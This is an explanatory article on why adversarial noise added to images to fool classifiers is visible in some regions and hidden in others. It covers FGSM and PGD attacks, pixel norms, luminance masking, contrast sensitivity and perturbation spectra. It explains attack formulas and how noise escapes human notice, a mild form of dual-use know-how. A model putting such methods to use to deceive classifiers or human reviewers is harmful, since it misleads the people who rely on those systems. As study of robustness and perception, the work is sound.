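# Why adversarial image noise is visible in some regions and hidden in others: luminance masking, contrast sensitivity and texture masking

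## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is its size measured in pixels and in contrast?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that makes a model err while leaving the content the same to a person. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, and the change is usually a faint pattern of noise. In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of an umbrella until a standard network classified it as a slug with more than 99% certainty. Research on such attacks needs to limit the size of the change, because otherwise an attacker could replace the umbrella with a picture of a slug. The usual limit is a maximum change in any pixel value, such as 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, and it is the same for every pixel in the image.

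People see a perturbation more easily in some parts of an image than in others. Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI*, reprint a demonstration from an older review of image processing, in which the same amount of noise is added to the sky in one picture and to rocks in another. The noise is easier to see on the sky. That noise was ordinary rather than adversarial, but attacks behave the same way. The perturbation left visible patterns in the umbrella photograph, and Göpfert and colleagues note that observers pick out such patterns particularly in very homogeneous regions. *GreedyFool* (2020) includes a cruder comparison, using 3-by-3-pixel patches with a magnitude of 100, far above any normal limit. The patches stand out in a smooth region but are hard to recognise in a textured one.

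### How an attack chooses its changes

A classifier learns by reducing a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct class. An attacker who can read the network's weights holds them fixed and changes the image instead, so that the loss rises. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that channel became slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, keeps only the sign of each entry and takes one step:

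η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y the correct label, θ the network's weights, J the loss, η the perturbation and ε the limit. Each channel goes up by ε if its entry is positive and down by ε if its entry is negative.

When each channel has its own limit on how far it can change, the best move is to ignore the size of the gradient and use only its sign. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all channels, of gradient times change. Changing one channel doesn't reduce how far the others can change, so the sum is largest when every channel moves the full distance in the direction that raises the loss, however weak its gradient. Moon, An and Song (2019) explain in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* that the permitted changes form a box, and that the solution of the linearised problem lies at one of its corners,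 where every coordinate is at its limit.

Such faint changes work because their effects add up across many inputs. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the sign step moves its output by εmn, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. This grows with n, while the largest change to any one input stays at ε. The effects of random noise of the same amplitude mostly cancel out. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so if the weights are equal in magnitude, the sign step moves the output about 388 times (√150,528) as far as random signs typically would.

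This matters for visibility because the sign step changes pixels by the full allowance in both sky and gravel. A channel changes by less only if its gradient is exactly zero or if the pixel is already so close to black or white that the full step would take its value past the end of the scale.

Later attacks repeat the step. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each channel by one level per step, recomputed the gradient each time, and clipped any value more than ε from the original. For a limit of 8, their rule gives ten steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied the same procedure, which they called projected gradient descent (PGD), and restarted it from many random points inside the box. PGD is now a default test of robustness in computer vision, according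 to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025).

Iterated attacks do not always change every pixel by the full limit. Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence with a limit of 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, and found the perturbations mostly at corners of the box, where every channel has changed by the full limit. Results were similar on ImageNet, which has larger photographs. But *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 successful images from AutoAttack, a widely used attack suite, with a limit of 4, and found that only 70% of the changes on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet were exactly at the limit. Some of the gap may arise because attacks succeed before they reach the limit. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended network, and each step was a quarter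 of the limit, so three steps could change a channel by at most three-quarters of the limit.

### Three norms, and what they leave out

The limit ε is a bound on the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, and researchers call it the L-infinity budget. They usually write it as a fraction of the pixel range, for example 8/255. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the three norms in common use. For a perturbation with entries δᵢ:

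- L0 is the number of pixels that differ at all.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L-infinity is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

A perturbation that changes every channel of a 224-by-224 image by 8 levels has an L0 of 50,176 pixels, an L2 of about 3,100 levels and an L-infinity of 8. Turning one black pixel white gives an L0 of 1, an L2 of about 440 and an L-infinity of 255. The first change is therefore bigger by L0 and L2, and the second is bigger by L-infinity. All three norms are calculated from the perturbation δ alone, so the same δ has the same norm on a blank wall and on a hedge. The norms also don't depend on how the noise is arranged. Moving whole pixels of noise to random new positions can turn broad blotches into fine grain without changing any of the three.

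The researchers who adopted the norms already knew this. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric matches human perceptual similarity perfectly, and Mądry and colleagues left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research. A norm can also overstate how visible a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation of a photograph is almost invisible yet produces a large distance.

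The early case for the L-infinity limit was based on rounding. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one level, because an 8-bit image discards them. In their best-known figure, where a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon, ε corresponds to one level. The rounding argument doesn't justify a budget of 8/255, which is eight times larger. Kurakin and colleagues used budgets of up to 16 levels, on the grounds that people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

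In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (2020), Sen, Zhu and colleagues tested whether pixel norms track human perception. They surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel norms, and then recruited 68 online participants, 42 of whom passed the attention checks. Each participant started from a clean photograph, strengthened a perturbation step by step with the arrow keys, and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. The stopping point estimates the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change an observer can reliably tell from no change. If the L-infinity norm tracked perception, every kind of perturbation would reach its JND at the same value.

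On the panda, people noticed fast-gradient-sign noise at 4 levels, half the common budget of 8. On a photograph of a cat, a change confined to a central rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels went unnoticed until it reached 35 levels, but by 20 levels the network already classified the cat as a lynx. A defender who considers only changes of up to 8 levels would miss that attack. For each of the three photographs, the largest median just-noticeable difference among the study's ten perturbations was about 14 times the smallest. That ratio does not isolate the effect of texture, because the perturbations also differed in how much of the image they covered. Participants also had to decide for themselves what "just noticeable" meant, and a cautious person keeps pressing the key for longer.

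### From pixel levels to contrast

Vision science measures the light that reaches the eye. Luminance is the light that a surface sends towards the viewer per unit of area, weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength, in candelas per square metre. Contrast is a difference in luminance divided by the background or mean luminance, and there are several versions because stimuli differ in shape:

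- Weber contrast, (L_target − L_background) / L_background, suits a small object on a large even background.
- Michelson contrast, (L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min), suits a regular pattern such as stripes.
- RMS contrast, the standard deviation of luminance divided by its mean, suits noise and photographs, where one extreme pixel says little about the rest.

Pixel values must be converted to luminance before contrast is calculated, because the standard sRGB encoding gives dark tones a larger share of the levels than their share of the light, and the display reverses this. A grey pixel of value n, with V = n/255 above about 0.04, has a luminance of ((V + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 relative to the display's white. Grey 128 has a relative luminance of 0.216. Adding 8 levels gives 0.246, and subtracting 8 gives 0.188. A patch whose pixels take these two values has a Michelson contrast of (0.246 − 0.188)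 / (0.246 + 0.188), or about 13%. If half the pixels take each value, the RMS contrast is also 13%. A single pixel brightened by 8 levels on unchanged grey has a Weber contrast of about 14%. A budget of 8 levels is about 3% of the pixel range, but on this grey it produces a contrast more than four times that percentage.

| Change around grey 128 | Relative luminances | Michelson contrast |
|---|---|---|
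| ±1 level | 0.220 and 0.212 | 2% |
| ±4 levels | 0.231 and 0.202 | 7% |
| ±8 levels | 0.246 and 0.188 | 13% |
| ±16 levels | 0.279 and 0.162 | 27% |

These figures apply when red, green and blue change together. In a gradient attack, each channel changes according to the sign of its own gradient. Green contributes about 72% of a grey pixel's luminance, so when red and blue change in the opposite direction to green, the luminance contrast at ±8 drops to about 6% and the rest of the change is in colour. Ho and Wookey call the result "rainbow snow".

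The light a screen emits when showing black and the room light it reflects lower the contrast slightly further, because they raise both luminances by the same amount. *ColorVideoVDP* (Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues, 2024), a program that predicts visible differences between images or videos, adds this extra light to each pixel's own. For a monitor with a peak of 200 candelas per square metre, a black level of 0.2 and a 2% reflection of ordinary office lighting (250 lux), the 13% contrast falls by about half a percentage point.

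### Thresholds and visual angle

The detection threshold is the smallest contrast that an observer detects at a stated rate of correct answers. To keep the observer's caution from affecting the measurement, experimenters use forced choice: the computer picks one of several possible stimuli or positions, and the observer must name it, guessing if necessary. *Binocular Summation Is Intact in Intermittent Exotropia After Surgery* used a grating, a patch of smoothly varying stripes, shown for 167 milliseconds. Observers reported whether the stripes were vertical or horizontal, which they could guess correctly 50% of the time, and the threshold was the contrast that gave 80.3% correct answers. *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling* used four alternatives, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%, and accordingly set the threshold lower, at 62%. The cut-off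 is a convention, so thresholds from two laboratories can differ somewhat even if the observers see equally well.

Thresholds also depend on how fine the pattern is. Spatial frequency expresses this in cycles per degree (cpd), the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of visual angle. Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of the threshold, and plotting it against spatial frequency gives the contrast sensitivity function. To place pixel noise on that scale one needs the number of image pixels that span a degree at the eye, for which Mantiuk and colleagues use

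pixels per degree = π / (360 · arctan(w / 2rd))

with w the width of the screen, r the number of pixels across it, d the viewing distance in the same unit as w, and the arctangent in radians. A screen 60 cm wide with 2,560 pixels across, seen from 80 cm, gives 60 pixels per degree. The finest pattern it can show, alternating from one pixel to the next, then has a spatial frequency of 30 cpd, and a 224-pixel image spans less than 4 degrees.

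The conversions below assume 60 pixels per degree of visual angle on an ordinary desktop display, with one image pixel per screen pixel, unless an experiment set its own conditions. The numbers change under other conditions, because moving closer or enlarging the image makes the noise look coarser, and a bright room reduces its contrast.

*Impact of intravitreal injection therapy on contrast sensitivity* describes the Mars chart, an eye test whose letters fall steadily in Weber contrast from 91% to 1.2%. If noise at 8/255 formed shapes as large as those letters on a plain grey wall, its 13% contrast would be roughly ten times that of the faintest letter. When the noise goes unnoticed in a photograph, the reasons must be its fine grain and what the photograph already contains at that spot.

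## How does background brightness change the visibility of a fixed pixel change?

Vision researchers call the dependence of the smallest visible change on background brightness luminance masking. The simplest rule for it is Weber's law, which makes the smallest visible increment in luminance, ΔL, a constant fraction of the background luminance L:

ΔL / L = k

If the Weber fraction k is 2%, a viewer needs an extra 2 candelas per square metre to see a patch on a background of 100, but only 0.2 on a background of 10. The ratio of extra luminance to background luminance is the patch's Weber contrast, so under Weber's law the threshold contrast is the same at every brightness. An early study of image noise, *Visibility of noise in homogeneous and textured areas* (1985), found that average luminance strongly affects how visible noise is. As a first approximation, it recommended dividing the RMS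 noise by the average luminance, which applies Weber's law to noise.

### Where Weber's law fails

The law needs plenty of light. Silvestre, Arleo and Allard (2018), in *Internal noise sources limiting contrast sensitivity*, describe three ranges:

| Light | Smallest visible increment ΔL | Threshold contrast ΔL/L | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dim | constant | proportional to 1/L | linear law |
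| Dim | proportional to √L | proportional to 1/√L | de Vries-Rose law |
| Bright | proportional to L | constant | Weber's law |

Silvestre and colleagues attribute each range to a different source of noise. In very dim light, the limit is spontaneous activity early in the visual system, which acts like a constant faint glow. In the middle range, it is the randomness of light itself. If a patch of retina absorbs 100 photons on average, the count varies by about 10 from one moment to the next, or 10%. At 10,000 photons, it varies by about 100, or 1%. An increment has to stand out from that variation, so ΔL grows with the square root of L. In bright light, photon noise becomes relatively small, and the limit is neural noise added after the visual system has converted the signal to contrast.

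The cause of the square-root range is not settled, but it matters less for the visibility of noise than the shape of the curve. *Light adaptation controls visual sensitivity by adjusting the speed and gain* reproduces the same thresholds with a model in which the eye adds up light over a longer time as the background gets dimmer.

The ranges also shift with pattern size. Silvestre and colleagues tested four observers at light levels equivalent to roughly 0.02 to 2,300 candelas per square metre, seen through a 3 mm pupil. As light increased, coarse patterns, from 0.25 to 4 cycles per degree, mostly went from the linear law to Weber's law. Fine patterns, at 8 and 16 cycles per degree, followed the de Vries-Rose (square-root) law in dim light and reached Weber's law only at higher light levels. *Rapid Adaptation of Night Vision* found a similar split in the rods, the receptors for dim light.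 Thresholds followed Weber's law for spots 1.3 degrees wide and the square-root law for spots 0.08 degrees wide. At 60 pixels per degree, those spots would be 78 and 5 pixels wide, so the square-root law matters most for fine-grained noise.

According to *Contrast Sensitivity Functions for HDR Displays*, contrast sensitivity rises with background luminance and levels off at 200 candelas per square metre. White on an office screen is about that bright, so sensitivity is still rising with luminance across nearly all the tones in a displayed photograph.

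### What the display does to a fixed change

An attack budget is measured in pixel levels, which a display converts to light nonlinearly. *Flikcer* (2021), a browser extension that checks videos for flashes that could trigger seizures, models this conversion as a power of 2.2 with a small offset for black, which is close to the sRGB curve. If luminance L is proportional to n^2.2, where n is the pixel level, then one extra level adds light in proportion to n^1.2, or about L^0.55. The same change in pixel level therefore adds less light in dark regions than in bright ones.

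The display's power curve offsets much of Weber's law, but not all of it. If one grey is 100 times as luminous as another, Weber's law says it needs a luminance increment 100 times as large for a change to be visible. The display's steps are only about 12 times as large there, so the threshold in pixel levels is about 8 times as high. It would be 100 times as high if pixel levels were proportional to light. A full offset would need a logarithmic curve. The power curve comes much closer to cancelling the de Vries-Rose law, under which the luminance threshold grows 10 times over the same range.

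By Weber's law alone, a fixed pixel change should be easiest to see in dark regions, but room light reflected from the screen makes it harder to see there. *Perceived contrast on displays with different luminance ranges* (Sund, 2022) calculates this reflected light by multiplying the illuminance at the screen's surface by a reflection coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.005, an operating room at 2,000 lux adds 10 candelas per square metre to every pixel, which is little compared with the light from a white region but far more than the light from a black one.

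The table gives the Michelson contrast of noise that moves grey pixels 8 levels up and down. The first contrast column assumes a display with perfect black in a dark room. The other two are for the office monitor described earlier.

| Background level | No stray light | Office, 250 lux | Bright room, 1,000 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 58% | 23% | 9% |
| 32 | 40% | 25% | 13% |
| 64 | 24% | 21% | 15% |
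| 128 | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| 192 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 240 | 8% | 7% | 7% |

In the dark room, the noise has more than seven times as much contrast at level 16 as at level 240, but in the bright room this difference almost disappears. The extra light also makes the eye more sensitive, but not enough to make up for the lost contrast. At level 16, the bright room raises the luminance about sevenfold, which improves sensitivity by a factor of 2.7 under the de Vries-Rose law, while the contrast of the noise drops by a factor of 6.7.

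Sund's own experiment separates the effect of the eye from that of the display. He used a medical screen whose levels follow a standard curve built from measured thresholds, so that each step should be equally visible at any brightness. Ten observers reported whether faint bars ran vertically or horizontally on dark, mid-grey and bright backgrounds. For coarse bars, thresholds were about the same at all three brightnesses, as intended. Bars one pixel wide needed almost ten times as much contrast, and they were hardest to see on the dark background of the dimmest setting, where black was 1 candela per square metre. When Sund raised black to 12 and recalibrated the screen, that disadvantage disappeared. So a display curve can cancel luminance masking for a coarse pattern and leave it in place for a finer one. Another explanation Sund offers for the disadvantage is that eyes adapted to the bright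 parts of a scene lose sensitivity in the dark parts, and the dimmest setting had the largest ratio of white to black.

### The Chou-Li curve

Software that has to decide how far it may change a pixel usually skips the physics and uses a curve in pixel levels. The best-known one goes back to Chou and Li (1995), in *A perceptually tuned subband image coder*, who wanted an image compressor to discard details that people would not miss. In the form that later models use, the threshold T depends on B, the average pixel level around the pixel:

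- T = 17(1 − √(B/127)) + 3, for B up to 127
- T = 3(B − 127)/128 + 3, for B above 127

*A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation* (Wu, Shi and Lin) and *Active Image Indexing* (Fernandez, Douze and colleagues, 2022) leave out the "+ 3" in the dark branch. Without it, the threshold falls almost to zero at level 126 and jumps to 3 at level 127. People would then see practically any change on one grey and miss a change of 2 levels on the next, which can't be right. The branches meet when the "+ 3" is included, so it was almost certainly intended.

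The curve gives a threshold of 20 levels at black, 3 at mid-grey and 6 at white. Its dark branch, 17(1 − √(B/127)) + 3, equals 8 when the background level B is about 63. A change of 8 levels is therefore below threshold only on backgrounds darker than level 63, because the bright branch never exceeds 6. On mid-grey, 8 levels is more than two and a half times the threshold.

The curve also predicts that a change of 16 levels stays hidden only below level 7, which is nearly black, and that a change of 4 levels is visible only between about levels 112 and 170. Fernandez and colleagues report that a limit of 4 left a visible perturbation in their example photograph, especially in flat regions such as sea and sky. If that sky was brighter than level 170, the curve wrongly predicted that the change would be hidden there.

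The bright branch expresses Weber's law in pixel units. Converting its thresholds to luminance with the sRGB curve gives a contrast of 5.2% at level 128, 5.3% at level 192 and 5.4% at level 240.

The dark branch is harder to justify. On the office monitor at 250 lux, black has a luminance of about 1.8 candelas per square metre, and raising it by 20 levels adds 1.4, a contrast of 78%. Mid-grey is about 25 times as luminous as black, so the de Vries-Rose law predicts that the threshold contrast at black is five times that at mid-grey, or about 25%, which takes a change of about 7 levels rather than 20. Wu and colleagues support the higher figure with a demonstration in which they brightened the centre of a black patch. Viewers could not see a change of 5 levels, could hardly see 15 even when staring, and mostly saw 30 easily. But the result depends on the screen and the room. On the same monitor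 in a dark room, black is 0.2 candelas per square metre, and those 20 levels add seven times the background luminance.

The curve's input, B, is a pixel level rather than a luminance, so the curve gives the same thresholds for a phone in sunlight and a cinema screen. It also has no term for the size or shape of the change, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models working pixel by pixel cannot account for spatial frequency. Some compression models do describe the display. *Luminance-Model-Based DCT Quantization for Color Image Compression* adds the stray light on the screen to the light of the image and includes the width of a pixel in degrees of visual angle.

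### What people see when the change is noise

Thresholds for a patch or a set of bars may not apply to noise, which attacks usually add. Bourbon, Hillairet and colleagues (2022), in *New visual noise measurement on a versatile laboratory setup in HDR conditions*, tested noise for DXOMARK, a company that rates smartphone cameras. They took grey patches from real photographs and changed the average lightness while keeping the noise the same. Lightness here is L*, a scale from 0 for black to 100 for white that runs roughly in step with pixel levels. Eleven analysts then matched each patch to a scale of patches with known noisiness.

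The noise looked strongest at a lightness of 50, about pixel level 119. At 20 and 80, or about levels 48 and 198, sensitivity was only about 20% lower. The Chou-Li curve has its minimum in nearly the same place but is far steeper on the dark side, where the threshold at level 48 is about 2.7 times the threshold at level 119. The analysts rated noise they could already see, whereas the Chou-Li curve shows when noise becomes visible, and brightness may have a larger effect near that threshold. No patch was darker than a lightness of 17, so the experiment didn't test what happens close to black.

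Bourbon and colleagues also varied the grey around the patch. Even when the surround differed from the patch by 50 units of lightness, the ratings moved by less than one just noticeable difference. So for noise that people can already see, the brightness of the region itself matters more than the brightness of its surroundings.

VIPLab's *Masking of Gaussian Noise in Color Images* (2025) summarises a larger experiment by Calvo, Latorre-Carmona and colleagues. It used synthetic colour patches at four luminances and four strengths of Gaussian noise, in which small deviations are common and large ones rare. The 68 observers, a figure from VIPLab's *IMaLeVICS at IbPRIA 2025 in Coimbra* (2025), made more than 10,000 judgments, each time picking the noisier of two patches. The stronger the noise already present, the more extra noise they needed to tell the patches apart, in line with Weber's law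 applied to noise strength.

The effect of luminance depended on how strong the noise was. Brighter patches hid weak noise better, but people noticed medium and strong noise most around the middle luminances, as the DXOMARK analysts did. Adversarial noise is usually weak, so the first result is probably more relevant, and it is the opposite of what the dark branch of the Chou-Li curve predicts. It is not decisive, because both patches in each pair contained noise, so observers never had to detect noise on a clean background. The researchers call for tests closer to the detection threshold. Until someone runs them, the claim that 8 levels of noise disappear in the shadows rests mainly on tests with patches and bars, and on how dark the viewer's screen gets.

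## Which scales of noise is the eye most sensitive to?

Noise mixes patterns of many sizes, from single-pixel grain to broad mottling, and people can see some sizes at much lower contrast than others. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF), the inverse of the threshold contrast at each spatial frequency, describes this for patterns on a uniform background. According to *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025), it peaks between 2 and 4 cycles per degree (cpd). At 60 pixels per degree, the resolution a viewer gets from a full-HD television at three screen heights, one light-dark pair at the peak is 15 to 30 pixels wide.

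### Measuring the curve

Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, measured the contrast sensitivity curve on themselves. Each looked with one eye at a striped grating on a cathode-ray screen with a mean luminance of 500 candelas per square metre. The grating came and went every two seconds while the mean luminance stayed constant, and the observer adjusted its contrast until the stripes were barely detectable. A drug kept the eye from refocusing, and a 2.5 mm artificial pupil fixed the amount of light entering it. In a window 2 degrees wide, sensitivity was highest at 4 cycles per degree and fell at lower and higher frequencies.

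Sensitivity fell at low frequencies partly because the window showed fewer than four cycles, which raised thresholds. With a window 10 degrees wide, sensitivity below 3 cycles per degree was substantially higher. The observers set their own thresholds, but any extra caution should move the whole curve up or down more than it changes its shape.

Campbell and Robson then tested whether thresholds for smooth gratings could predict thresholds for other patterns. A square-wave grating, which has hard-edged bars, is the sum of a smooth grating of the same frequency and weaker smooth gratings at three, five, seven and higher odd multiples of that frequency. The main component has 4/π, or 1.273, times the contrast of the square wave. If only that component matters at threshold, people should be 1.273 times as sensitive to hard-edged bars as to smooth ones. The measured ratio was 1.280, and it held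 at all but the lowest frequencies.

Observers could tell the two gratings apart only when the component at three times the main frequency reached its own contrast threshold. At 8 cpd, this took about 40 times the contrast needed to see the grating at all. The extra component is at 24 cpd and has a third of the main component's contrast, so the threshold at 24 cpd must be about 13 times the threshold at 8 cpd. Campbell and Robson concluded that the nervous system has separate mechanisms for different ranges of spatial frequency. Noise therefore becomes visible when its contrast within one of these ranges crosses the threshold for that range, so its total contrast is a poor guide to its visibility.

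Most later experiments use Gabor patches, which are gratings that fade out smoothly at the edges, because a sharp edge would add other frequencies. A single experiment usually varies only two or three conditions, so *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines 18 datasets, with about 2,300 data points, and fits one model to all of them. The model predicts sensitivity from spatial frequency, flicker rate, luminance, colour, patch area and distance from the centre of gaze.

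The model's typical error is 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5, which is within the range of differences between observers. Because procedures varied between laboratories, Ashraf and colleagues let each dataset shift up or down as a whole, so the shape of the curve is better established than its height.

### Why the curve falls, and what moves it

Sensitivity falls at high frequencies mainly because the eye's optics blur the image. Ashraf and colleagues note that optics alone can explain this loss for patterns with a fixed number of cycles that a person looks at directly. Sensitivity falls at low frequencies because of lateral inhibition, in which nerve cells reduce their neighbours' responses. This helps people see over a large range of luminances, but it weakens the response to gradual changes across an image.

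Lateral inhibition suppresses coarse patterns less when they flicker, so someone who flips between a clean picture and an attacked one is more likely to see coarse noise than someone who looks only at the attacked picture.

Dim light lowers the contrast sensitivity curve, most of all at high spatial frequencies, so the peak moves towards coarser patterns. Campbell and Robson saw this when they reduced the screen's luminance to 0.05 candelas per square metre. Dark parts of a photograph should therefore hide fine grain better than coarse mottling of the same contrast.

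Area matters too. In castleCSF, at a fixed spatial frequency, sensitivity depends on the patch area a as

S ∝ √(a · a_c / (a + a_c))

where a_c is a critical area. If the patch is much smaller than a_c, four times the area doubles the sensitivity. If it is much larger, extra area makes hardly any difference. The critical area shrinks as the pattern gets finer, and at high frequencies the eye adds up the signal over a roughly fixed number of cycles. A wide sky therefore makes noise easier to detect than a small gap between branches does, and the advantage is greatest for coarse noise.

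Sensitivity also falls with distance from the centre of gaze, most steeply for fine patterns. This hardly matters for a 224-pixel image less than 4 degrees wide, but in a photograph that fills the screen, a viewer may miss fine noise by looking elsewhere.

### Colour

The visual system combines signals from three types of cone, the receptors for daylight, into a luminance channel, a red-green channel and a yellow-violet channel. *What is visible across the visual field?* treats sensitivity in the three channels as relatively independent. In castleCSF, luminance sensitivity falls at both low and high frequencies, while sensitivity in the two colour channels stays roughly level at low frequencies and falls only at high ones. Ashraf and colleagues attribute this difference to much weaker lateral inhibition in the colour pathways.

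Colour vision is also less sharp. Ashraf and colleagues cite an estimate by Mullen (1985) that people can't see a pure red-green pattern above about 12 cpd, or 5 pixels per cycle at 60 pixels per degree. In their own model, the limit is 32 cpd or more for one set of reddish-greenish patches. They note that the experimenters had not adjusted those patches to each observer's eyes, so some luminance contrast probably remained and made the fine patterns visible. Leftover luminance contrast could also reveal adversarial noise, since no attacker adjusts it to a particular viewer's eyes.

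The heights of the three curves are harder to compare, because castleCSF measures contrast by the relative change in the response of each type of cone:

C = √[((ΔL/L)² + (ΔM/M)² + (ΔS/S)²) / 3]

Here L, M and S are the responses of the cones most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. When a grey gets brighter without changing colour, all three ratios are equal and C is the ordinary contrast. A change between red and green can be visible even when L and M change only slightly, so red-green sensitivity looks very high in these units. But Mantiuk and colleagues note that the colour channels are much less sensitive than the main luminance channel to the patterns in complex images.

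To predict whether someone will see a mixture of luminance and colour contrast, castleCSF multiplies the contrast in each channel by that channel's sensitivity, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. The pattern is at threshold when the answer is 1. For example, a pattern at 80% of the luminance threshold and 60% of the red-green threshold is just visible, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. So a perturbation can be visible even when its luminance part and its colour part are each invisible alone.

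### A worked example: random noise of 8 levels

Suppose every pixel in a plain mid-grey region goes up or down by 8 levels at random, with red, green and blue changing together. The RMS contrast is about 13.5%. Because each pixel changes independently of its neighbours, this is white noise, which has equal energy (contrast squared) at all the spatial frequencies the pixel grid can represent.

An image has horizontal and vertical frequencies, so the possible patterns fill a square. At 60 pixels per degree the finest stripes along either axis have a frequency of 30 cpd, and the square runs from −30 to 30 cpd in each direction, an area of 3,600. The octave from 2 to 4 cpd (an octave is a doubling of frequency) is a ring inside it:

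π(4² − 2²) / 3,600 ≈ 1%

The RMS contrast in that ring is the total multiplied by the square root of the ring's share of the energy, so 13.5% × √0.0105 ≈ 1.4%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Spatial frequency | Pixels per cycle | Share of energy | RMS contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 cpd | 30–60 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 2–4 cpd | 15–30 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 4–8 cpd | 7.5–15 | 4% | 2.8% |
| 8–16 cpd | 3.75–7.5 | 17% | 5.5% |
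| above 16 cpd | under 3.75 | 78% | 11.9% |

Near the peak of the curve, Campbell and Robson could see gratings with a Michelson contrast below 1%. A 1% grating has an RMS contrast of about 0.7%, so the noise between 2 and 4 cpd has twice the contrast of a visible grating, and the noise between 4 and 8 cpd has four times the contrast of that grating.

That comparison overstates how visible the noise is. The visual system has channels tuned to orientation as well as frequency, and noise spreads its contrast over all orientations, while a grating concentrates it at one. If a channel picks up a quarter of the energy in a frequency ring, it receives half the RMS contrast. That would leave 0.7% between 2 and 4 cpd and 1.4% between 4 and 8 cpd, which is still enough to see on a flat field.

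The finest noise has far more contrast than coarser noise but is harder to see. If the threshold at 8 cpd is 1%, Campbell and Robson's ratio implies a threshold of about 13% at 24 cpd, or 9% as an RMS contrast. A channel that picks up a quarter of the energy above 16 cpd receives an RMS contrast of only 6%, which is below that threshold. So more than three-quarters of the noise's energy may be invisible, and people looking at a plain sky notice mottling several pixels wide.

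White noise is probably most visible slightly above the peak of the CSF. Its contrast doubles with each octave, so its visibility rises with spatial frequency until sensitivity starts to fall by more than half per octave. At 24 cpd the noise is clearly less visible than at 8 cpd, because its contrast per octave is three times as high but the threshold is 13 times as high. These are rough estimates, since they apply thresholds for gratings to noise.

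Doubling the image's width or halving the viewing distance lowers the resolution to 30 image pixels per degree and doubles the contrast in the 2–4 and 4–8 cpd rows, to 2.8% and 5.5%. At 120 pixels per degree, the contrast is half what it is at 60. A reader who zooms in on a figure in a paper can therefore see noise that was invisible at the original size.

If the red, green and blue changes are independent, as they roughly are in "rainbow snow", the luminance contrast falls to about 10%. The pattern is then about a quarter weaker in luminance between 2 and 8 cpd, and the rest of the change is in colour. By Mullen's estimate, people see none of the red-green noise above 12 cpd, so about 13% of its energy is at frequencies they can see.

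### Real attacks do not make white noise

An attack follows the gradient of the network's loss, so its noise is strongest at the frequencies the network responds to. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) found that the spectrum of a perturbation closely resembles the model's sensitivity to each frequency. That sensitivity peaks at middle and high frequencies in standard ImageNet models, but is concentrated at low frequencies in adversarially trained models, which learn from attacked images to become more robust.

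Many researchers had assumed that adversarial noise is mainly high-frequency. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) trace the assumption partly to the idea that noise people can't see must be fine, and also mention the early success of defences that blur or compress an image. Evidence against the assumption goes back to *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), which found that the spectrum of fast-gradient-sign noise varied with the dataset and the network.

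Maiya and colleagues averaged the frequency content of gradients over whole test sets. For standard networks, the average leaned towards high frequencies on CIFAR-10 but towards low and middle ones on ImageNet. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found a similar difference with a vision transformer, whose perturbations on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than those of the CIFAR-10 model and were strong in the middle range.

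"High frequency" in these studies means high relative to the pixel grid, but the frequency at the eye also depends on how large the image appears. People usually enlarge the tiny CIFAR-10 images to view them. At eight times the original width and 60 screen pixels per degree, the finest stripes in the image have a frequency of 3.75 cpd, close to the peak of the CSF. The network's high-frequency noise is then about as visible as noise of the same contrast can be.

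Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent spectra in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They ran projected gradient descent on ImageNet networks with a limit of 4 levels. The noise's power was low at the coarsest scales and rose towards the finest. The fast gradient sign method and attacks with an L2 limit gave similar spectra.

How far this differs from white noise depends on how they calculated power. According to their main text, they summed it over all orientations. White noise would then also rise with frequency, because a ring at a higher frequency contains more patterns. But their methods section describes averaging over orientations, which would make white noise flat and the rise evidence of a real bias toward fine grain. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that perturbations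 of a standard network were spread evenly over all frequencies. This matches white noise, and is high-frequency only compared with natural images, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies.

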